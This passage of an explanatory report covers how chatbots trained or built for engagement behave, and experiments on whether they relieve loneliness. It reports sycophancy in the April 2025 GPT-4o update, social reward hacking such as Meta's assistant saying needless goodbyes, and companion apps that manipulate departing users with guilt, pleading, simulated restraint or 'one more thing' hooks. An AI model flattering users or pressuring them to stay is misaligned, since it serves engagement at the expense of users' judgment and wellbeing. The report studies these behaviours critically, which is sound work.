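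The assistant also began saying "bye" when nobody was leaving. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The word appeared in 0.72 percent of replies from the version without the heart reward and in 2.8 percent of those from the most heavily trained version, which sometimes repeated it turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

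Chai's labels would have marked a friendly goodbye as a failure because the conversation ended there. Meta's reward favoured friendly goodbyes, even in the middle of a conversation. Neither signal measured whether it was a good time for the user to leave.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with approval ratings in late April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning it affirmed users' views and plans whether or not this was warranted. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

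OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, rating the replies on several reward signals, and making highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used newer training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

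Giving more weight to predicted user approval can favor flattery even if the primary signal stays the same. In a made-up example, a user describes a rash plan to leave their job. A candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 90 percent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If each signal makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5.

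The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The A/B test also looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

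The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just added thumbs ratings to the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, and a test that counts them will record the increase as an improvement.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and launched HH. It has since called this the wrong decision.

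The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described the restored version, from late March, as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

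OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Measuring long-term satisfaction should be a better way to catch advice that people come to regret. It is less likely to catch displacement, since Tomasz might be satisfied after three months even if he had stopped ringing his sister.

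It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal was to blame, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account, in which staff concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Meta's experiment is clearer evidence that training on approval can distort a chatbot's replies, because Meta varied only the weight given to hearts.

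### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5 percent of conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 23.2 percent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says that a company whose app earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment to delay the user.

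The researchers tested the apps by having GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, produced no such replies.

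In about a third of the manipulative replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it pleaded that it would suffer, pressed the user with questions, or offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie. In about 13 percent, it wrote as if it were restraining the user, for instance by grabbing their arm. In a few, it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, participants sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The four other tactics in the experiment also prolonged conversations, but by less.

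In general, the tactics drew extra messages partly by making people angry, while the "one more thing" reply made people curious. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely. A measure of conversation length would count all of these messages as engagement.

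In a further experiment, pleading and restraint made people more inclined to give up the app, which may give companies a reason to drop those tactics. The "one more thing" reply, the most effective tactic, did not have this effect, so it was among the least risky for the company. In a 2026 talk, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them, so knowing about the tactic may help users.

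The audit covers replies after a very short conversation with an AI playing the user, so the rates may be different for people who have had a companion for months. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so some possessive replies may come from characters they wrote to be possessive.

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned effect of fine-tuning. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes of the five apps, although it had published its use of training on conversation length. The company may have changed its system between 2023 and the audit, so its low rate does not rule out such training as a cause. But it does suggest that an app's rate is a poor indicator of how its developer trained it.

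### Social reward hacking

In AI safety research, *reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that conflicts with what the system's designers wanted. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues say *social reward hacking* occurs when an AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that favors short-term rewards in the AI's objective over the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. These rewards might be longer conversations, better ratings or more personal disclosures.

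The GPT-4o update fits best. Flattery is a social cue, and OpenAI had added a training reward that flattery could increase. Long-term harm is plausible but harder to establish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. However, the update was the default for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. The cases also don't show whether flattery changes how people see their friends and family, which researchers have tested separately.

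Meta's assistant is the clearest example of the link between a reward and a social cue, because the researchers could trace its needless goodbyes to the hearts. This was reward hacking through a social cue, but it caused no known harm to wellbeing. A chatbot that says "bye" too early is mostly a nuisance, and it might even lead someone to spend more time with their friends.

Chai's system had the relevant kind of reward, but Irvine and colleagues do not report what the winning replies had in common. Those replies may have worked through emotional appeals or by telling better stories. The word "hacking" is also awkward here because the designers wanted longer conversations. Kirk and colleagues' definition still allows for such a case, since it contrasts the reward with the user's wellbeing rather than with the designers' wishes.

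The companion apps' goodbyes clearly exert social influence, but the reward used in training is unknown. If a developer instructed the companion to plead with departing users, the AI was following that instruction, not using a trick it had discovered for raising its reward. Such a design, which steers people against their own interests, is usually called a *dark pattern*. The experiments also followed participants for only minutes, which is too short to establish lasting harm.

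### Deliberate design and side effects

Kirk and colleagues note that such behaviour can be a by-product of training or the result of deliberate engineering. The cases here combine the two. Chai deliberately made engagement its goal but left the choice of replies to a reward model. OpenAI deliberately added users' ratings to its training but had published principles against sycophancy, so the flattery was a side effect. Sometimes a company wants the trait itself. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises them.

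Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) likewise list badly chosen training objectives and commercial incentives as separate causes of harm in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. For example, a charity with no commercial incentive could still produce a companion that flatters users by training it on thumbs-up ratings, while a company that wanted clingy companions could get them with one line of instructions and no further training.

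The two causes need different remedies, because deleting an instruction to plead with users will not change a reward that favours pleading, and changing the reward may achieve little if the instruction remains. Flourish's clean record in the audit shows that a companion app can let users leave without pleading. It does not show which cause matters more, because Flourish also differs from the other apps in being a public benefit corporation, focusing on mental health, and not selling premium extras at the time.

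### What is publicly known about current practice

Most makers of companion apps do not publish what they train their models on. The best recent evidence comes from Meta, which lets users create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen successive versions of the model behind these characters, the last of which Meta released in April 2025. They state that they optimised the models "directly for product engagement metrics".

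Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. The team also built models to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help choose which replies to train on. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how widely people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much those users engaged with them.

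Nie and colleagues knew of the GPT-4o episode and found the same weakness in their own data. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. For this and other reasons, they decided not to use the predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that pushes a model hardest towards a high score.

The team's twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but the depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent in the live test. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. This is a sensible guard against Goodhart's law, but it protects engagement. The published tests do not measure loneliness or time with other people, and a week-long test would be too short to detect most changes in a friendship.

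OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This goal gives OpenAI a reason to prefer versions that people return to every day, one of the measures on which HH had done well, but it is not evidence of which rewards the company uses in training.

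## Loneliness after a chat and after two weeks: two experiments

Chai and Meta measured whether changes to a chatbot kept people talking. Two academic teams have tested whether the talking makes people less lonely, and their results seem to conflict. A team led by Julian De Freitas, who also led the audit of companion apps' goodbyes, found that talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues found that students who texted a stranger every day became less lonely, while students who texted a chatbot did no better than those who kept a diary.

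Most of the conflict between the two experiments' results comes from timing. De Freitas's team measured people's loneliness within minutes of a chat, while the UBC team measured it after two weeks of daily chats had ended.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues first looked for lonely people among existing users. Users expressed loneliness outright in about 5 percent of 3,201 Cleverbot conversations, for instance by writing "I've never had a friend before I met you." These conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the others, so a company that rewards long conversations is partly rewarding conversations with lonely people. Loneliness also came up in 19.5 percent of Replika's App Store reviews but only 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's, and the reviews that mentioned it gave higher ratings. These reviews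 are weak evidence that the apps help, since lonely people who got nothing from an app may have deleted it without writing a review.

The team therefore ran an experiment in April 2023. They recruited 601 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them spend fifteen minutes in one of five ways. One group talked to "Jessie", a chatbot built on a version of GPT-3 and instructed to be creative, interesting and very talkative. A second group talked to the same chatbot but thought Jessie was human. The other three groups typed messages to another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone doing nothing.

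Everyone answered the three-question UCLA loneliness scale before and after the fifteen minutes. The scale usually measures general loneliness, but here people answered according to how they felt at that moment. The effect size *d* in the table is the change in score divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores differ. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

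| Fifteen minutes spent | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Talking to the chatbot, believing it human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

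Loneliness fell by about seven points after a conversation with the chatbot or with a person. The fall after watching YouTube videos narrowly missed statistical significance, so they may help a little too. The human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a friend. Each group had only about fifty people, so either the chatbot or the stranger could still be better than the other at reducing loneliness.

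The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question about what they had just answered, but the results held when they included those people. They also excluded the 63 percent of the disguised-chatbot group who realized they were talking to a chatbot. Those who remained may have been unusually trusting or had unusually good conversations, so their slightly larger fall in loneliness is poor evidence that believing the chatbot is human reduces loneliness further.

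### Expectations of the chatbot

Before they started, participants also predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel afterwards. On a scale of 0 to 100, people about to talk to the chatbot expected 43.6 on average and then reported 34.5. People about to talk to a person expected 36.3 and reported 32.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups reported similar levels of loneliness afterwards, even though the chatbot group had predicted a clearly higher level.

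De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people underestimate AI companions and may avoid something that would help them. But participants underestimated YouTube by nearly as much, expecting a loneliness score of 45.1 and reporting 36.8, so part of the error may be unrelated to AI. A year later, the team asked 246 other people to imagine a week of daily chats. They predicted that each chat would lower their loneliness by 4.4 points, compared with an actual drop of 5.9 among people who did the chats. The difference was significant only when the researchers pooled all seven days, not in a model that allowed for repeated answers from the same person. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised expectations by then.

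### A week of daily chats

The 2024 study tested whether the relief lasts. The chatbot now ran on GPT-4 and kept a short summary of what it had learnt about each user, which it updated after every ten messages from them and could draw on the next day. For a week, 314 people talked to it for fifteen minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after. A control group of 362 people had no chatbot and only rated their loneliness once a day.

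Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. It fell most on the first day and by about the same amount on each later day, so people did not tire of the chatbot within the week. Users' loneliness just after a chat was also lower than the control group's on all seven days, though the difference was clearly significant on only four.

In the chatbot group, 23 percent of people dropped out, compared with 14 percent in the control group, which could have left the chatbot group with its happier users. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts, and when they compared people of similar age and background.

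How lonely people felt before their next chat indicates whether the chats made them less lonely in general. The chatbot's users averaged 36.6 before their chats, which made them about as lonely as the control group, who had no chatbot and averaged 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five.

Loneliness fell over the week by about 0.9 points a day among the chatbot's users, but by about 1.4 points a day among people who only filled in the questionnaire. Without this control group, the decline among users would have looked like a cumulative benefit. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that being asked about one's loneliness every day may itself feel like care. People may also give milder answers when they see the same questions again.

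The team worded its claim more exactly in the later version. In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they refer instead to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". In his later paper on attachment, De Freitas describes the benefits as acute rather than durable and writes that they "do not accumulate across sessions".

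### Feeling heard

A further experiment tested which features of a chatbot relieve loneliness. In May 2024, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to spend fifteen minutes with one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. One was the caring companion from the week-long study, another was a general assistant told to be formal and unemotional, and the third would help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Afterwards, participants rated how much they felt heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how well the chatbot performed, for example at keeping track of the conversation.

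| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard (out of 100) | Performance (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| General assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited assistant | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the general assistant did (*d* = 0.38) and by 9.2 points more than the limited one (*d* = 0.50). All three used the same model, so the size of the reduction depended heavily on how the developers had instructed the model to talk.

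The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. Feeling heard accounted for about 6 points of the companion's advantage over the general assistant and about 8 points of its advantage over the limited one. Performance accounted for 1 to 3 points in each comparison.

This makes feeling heard a good candidate for the mechanism, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the companion reduces loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not randomize whether they felt heard. They also measured that feeling at the same time as loneliness, so a pleasant 15-minute chat could have improved both answers. The chatbots also differed in other ways, since the companion had a human name and showed users that "Jessie is writing", while both assistants labelled each message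 as AI-generated.

The journal version reports that neither unburdening oneself nor being distracted is enough to explain why a chat helps. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar De Freitas gave at that business school, the chatbot also did better than journaling, in which people unburden themselves without a listener.

According to the seminar account, lonelier people also benefited more. This is encouraging if it holds up, but people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time, whatever happens in between. Comparing equally lonely people with and without the chatbot separates its effect from this tendency.

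Asking people about loneliness before and after they talk to a caring chatbot may also reveal what the experiment is about. The team repeated the comparison with 713 people and asked only at the end. Loneliness averaged 25.6 after the companion and 36.9 after the limited assistant (*d* = 0.40), so asking beforehand had not produced the effect. Participants may still have guessed what answer the researchers wanted after spending fifteen minutes with an attentive chatbot.

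### Two weeks with Sam or a stranger

The UBC team studied lasting loneliness in 296 students in their first semester, when many have just left their friends and family. Li (2025) first reported the trial in a thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* published it in 2026.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks on Discord, a messaging app, for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student picked at random, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the students filled in a short survey every day and the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15.

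Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that the team had designed Sam around research on what makes a friend supportive. Sam listened, asked follow-up questions, acknowledged feelings and showed enthusiasm for good news. It used emojis and was meant to write like another first-year student. The researchers instructed it to behave like a perfect roommate.

Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9 percent, compared with around 2 percent for both the students who texted Sam and those who kept the diary. The UCLA scale starts at 20, not 0, so a 9 percent fall is larger than it sounds. On the full scale, a student who began at 40 would drop to about 36, nearly a fifth of the way to the lowest possible score.

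The students' sense of isolation and their positive mood also improved only with a human partner. But students who texted Sam reported less negative mood than those who kept the diary. Li compares the chatbot to a painkiller, which treats the symptom for a while.

Students sent between eight and ten messages a day whether they were writing to Sam or to a person. A company that judged the two partners by engagement during the trial would therefore have rated them about equal, despite the difference in loneliness.

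The chat rooms stayed open for another week, during which the students were free to stop. In that week, 33 percent of those with a human partner kept using them, compared with 14 percent of those with Sam and 3 percent of the diarists. About a third of the human pairs had also exchanged contact details.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments agree more than their headlines suggest. People who talked to De Freitas's chatbot felt less lonely just afterwards, and Li told 404 Media that people do say they feel better if asked right after an interaction. Neither team found that daily chats made people progressively less lonely.

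The teams still seem to disagree about how the chatbot compares with a human partner, since De Freitas found it equal to a stranger and Li found it worse. Timing may explain this too. Fifteen minutes with an anonymous Mechanical Turk worker offers little more than company, while two weeks of messages with someone on the same campus can start a friendship, which a measurement after fifteen minutes would be too early to detect.

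One of De Freitas's two objections to the UBC trial is that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, as his own chatbot did in the week-long study. Li said in her interview with Hepburn that her collaborators at the University of Pennsylvania had given Sam a memory, so that it could pick up a conversation about, say, a barbecue the student had mentioned three days earlier.

His stronger objection is that the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, whereas nobody can meet Sam. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that this meeting may have given the pairs some initial trust. It could explain part of the human partners' success, and a trial in which the pairs never meet would show how much. But it cannot explain why texting with Sam helped no more than writing one sentence in a diary.

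Several other differences might explain Sam's poor result:

- **Time spent.** De Freitas's participants had to talk for fifteen minutes a day, while the students only had to send one meaningful message. In the week-long study, people who sent more messages had slightly larger falls in loneliness. More time with Sam might have helped, but longer use can also go badly: Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, found that 28 days of assigned chats made French adults lonelier.
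- **The comparison.** Writing a sentence about one's day is a more demanding comparison than only filling in a questionnaire, because it may itself help a little. De Freitas's chatbot beat journaling as well, however, when his team measured momentary loneliness.
- **The model.** Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model even then, and a better one might make better company. Sam's messages were not short of sympathy, though, and the feeling of being heard is what De Freitas's team thought mattered most.
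- **Room to improve.** Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and a chatbot may do more for people who are. But students with a human partner started out in the same position and still improved.
- **The size of the trial.** On some days of the week-long study, the chatbot's users and the control group differed by only about 0.14 standard deviations, even just after a chat. A trial with about a hundred people per group would usually miss a gap that small. The near-identical falls for Sam and the diary give no sign of a hidden benefit, but they do not rule out a slight one.

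Using students as participants also limits how widely the result applies. Dunn told UBC Psychology that students have many opportunities for social interaction, and that AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. A university can pair up its first-years at almost no cost, but an eighty-year-old who cannot leave the house may have no such partner. The UBC researchers also stress that their trial does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier.

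### Giving support as the missing ingredient

Sam's failure is odd if feeling heard relieves loneliness, because Sam was the better listener. Li's team had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations for empathy and engagement, and Sam scored well above the human partners on both. An AI rater might favour sympathy written by an AI, but the health professionals in the study Bloom cites also preferred ChatGPT's expressions of sympathy.

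But the students expressed much less empathy to Sam than to each other. This led the researchers to suggest that "people may also need the opportunity to provide empathy", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot*. Li thinks that people feel they matter when they give support as well as receive it.

This fits Baumeister and Leary's idea of a need to belong, which requires concern on both sides. It could also reconcile the two mechanisms, because being heard might be enough to make someone feel better for an evening, but a lasting change might require being useful to another person.

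But the trial did not test this. The researchers varied whom the students talked to, which changed more than how much support the students gave. Sam was always cheerful and never had a bad week, so there was little to comfort it about. The students may have lacked empathy only because Sam did not need any, and this may have nothing to do with why they stayed lonely.

A homesick classmate can also say "me too" and mean it, which may help more than a well-phrased paragraph from a chatbot. A classmate can invite you to a study group, and you may meet their friends. Li raises both possibilities. If they explain the result, the students became less lonely because they had found company, and improving a chatbot's conversation would not have the same effect.

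Experiments that change one thing at a time could separate these explanations. Researchers could have one student in each pair mostly talk about their troubles for two weeks while the other mostly listens and encourages. If Li's idea is right, the listeners would become less lonely too, perhaps even more so than the talkers. Researchers could also remove the chance of an invitation by pairing strangers at distant universities who never meet or learn each other's names. If the benefit then disappeared, the study groups and new friends would seem more important than the exchange of sympathy.

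Some evidence on giving support comes from a trial that did not involve AI. In *Prosocial Engagement Reduces Loneliness Among Older Adults*, Jiang, Yeung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 375 people aged 50 to 70 to either volunteering or a course of psychological education. The volunteers gave support by telephone to lonely people over 65 who lived alone in poverty, and volunteering reduced loneliness. According to the *Study protocol of the 'HEAL-HOA' dual randomized controlled trial*, the comparison group's course was combined with social gatherings, so it is less likely that the volunteers benefited merely from getting out and meeting people. But each volunteer also talked regularly to someone who was glad of the call, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of giving support from that of having company.

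An experiment could also compare two versions of Sam, one that claims to be homesick and asks for advice and one that stays as cheerful as before. If comforting the homesick Sam left students less lonely two weeks later, the result would support the idea that people need to give care, but it would also mean that a chatbot can satisfy that need by pretending. Companion apps already send similar pleas to users who are leaving, and this result would give their makers another reason to build companions that seem to need looking after.

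## A month with relationship-seeking AI: a randomised trial

De Freitas's caring companion relieved loneliness far better over fifteen minutes than a formal assistant built on the same model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a warmer manner over a month. Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the paper on social reward hacking, ran the trial with researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

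The trial studied *relationship-seeking AI*, meaning a model that acts as if it wants a bond with the user. It jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had personal experiences, reveals more about "itself" over time and signals that it is invested in the user. If a user wrote that he had eaten lunch alone again, a relationship-seeking model might reply that it hated to think of him sitting there by himself, while a relationship-avoiding one might list ways to meet colleagues.

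### The two trials

The main trial had 2,026 adults, recruited to match the UK census. They talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent finished. The researchers randomised three things for each person: which of five versions of the model they got, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking; whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy debates; and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. Each of the twenty combinations had about a hundred people, so most results compare larger groups, such as everyone with a relationship-seeking version against everyone with a relationship-avoiding one.

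In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. Their answers show roughly how people respond after a month without the daily chats. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than differences within either.

Giving the model a memory made no difference to most outcomes, although 83.6 percent of the people whose model had one noticed the personalisation. People also thought the relationship-seeking versions were more personalised than the others, even when those versions remembered nothing. These results make it less likely that Sam failed in the UBC trial because of a poor memory.

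### Steering vectors

All five versions were the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. A *steering vector* is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the *multiplier*, which sets how much of the vector to add. A multiplier of 0.5 adds half the vector, while a negative multiplier subtracts it and pushes the model the other way. The five versions had multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

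To find v, the researchers had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained the vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. In a check with 297 people, the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as the multiplier rose, with little loss of coherence.

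Instructing a model to be warm or cold would have been easier than steering it, but users can undo an instruction. In simulated conversations, asking instructed models to be less friendly cut their relationship-seeking scores by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a similar request changed a strongly steered model's score by less than a quarter of a point. Unsteered Llama also changed its behaviour when asked, so the main comparisons exclude participants assigned to it (λ = 0).

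The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than participants encountered. People using the warmer versions were therefore probably also talking to a more flattering model, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrowed the distinction between *liking* and *wanting* from Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's research on addiction. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, as when a smoker craves cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

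The trial measured liking by asking people after every conversation to rate, from 0 to 100, how engaging and how likeable they found the AI. The main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, a weekly rating of how sad people felt when the conversations ended. Before and after the month, people also rated how likely they were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in future. At the end, they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish the study at once. Saying goodbye took a little more time and earned no extra pay.

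Sadness when something ends is an awkward measure of wanting, because people also feel sad when a holiday they liked is over. Behaviour is a clearer sign of craving, but these participants were paid to turn up every weekday, so they couldn't show craving by coming back more often. The UBC trial was a better test of craving because its third week was optional.

### Fading appeal and growing attachment

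After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People tiring of the relationship-seeking versions explains only about half of this change. Ratings of those versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points.

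The table shows how far the two groups differed. Most figures are averages over the month, but those for future companionship and consciousness come from the final survey.

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +5.4 |
| How likeable it was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
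| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |

Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the versions, even the coldest, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking ones. The rise came mainly from the final week, when people were about to lose their AI. This looks more like ordinary regret at an ending than a bond that deepened week by week. But the ending doesn't explain the difference between versions as easily, since everyone faced it.

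Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the AI and less connected to it. These ratings fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, in which novelty also wears off but connection normally grows. Still, at the estimated rates, the relationship-seeking versions lost only about 2 points of their 10-point lead, so their users still felt better understood than other users at the end of the month.

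Participants' intention to seek AI companionship is probably the best evidence of wanting, because the researchers could compare it with each person's answer before the trial. It was higher after a month with a relationship-seeking version, and 7.4 points higher after emotional conversations than after political ones. A single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later. The question was only about AI, so we don't know whether participants also wanted human company less.

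The evidence from goodbyes is less clear. About 44 percent of people said goodbye after a month, compared with 28 percent after a single conversation, but these figures come from different trials. Within the main trial, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ reliably, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how it would respond. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8 percent felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

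Outside the laboratory, some users do react strongly to losing a companion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes spikes of negative posts in a Reddit community for Character.AI users during outages, some mentioning withdrawal symptoms. Users who weren't bothered had little reason to post, so the posts don't show how common these reactions are.

### Wanting more while liking less

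Averages can hide what happens to individuals, so the researchers also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23.4 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. To express how much the type of AI mattered, they used a figure from epidemiology, the *number needed to harm*. It estimates how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be harmed:

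number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 20 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more fell into the group. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.32, this implies that about 26 percent of people with a relationship-seeking version fell into the group, compared with about 21 percent of the others (1 / (0.26 − 0.21) = 20). About four in five of the people with a relationship-seeking version who fell into the group would therefore have done so anyway.

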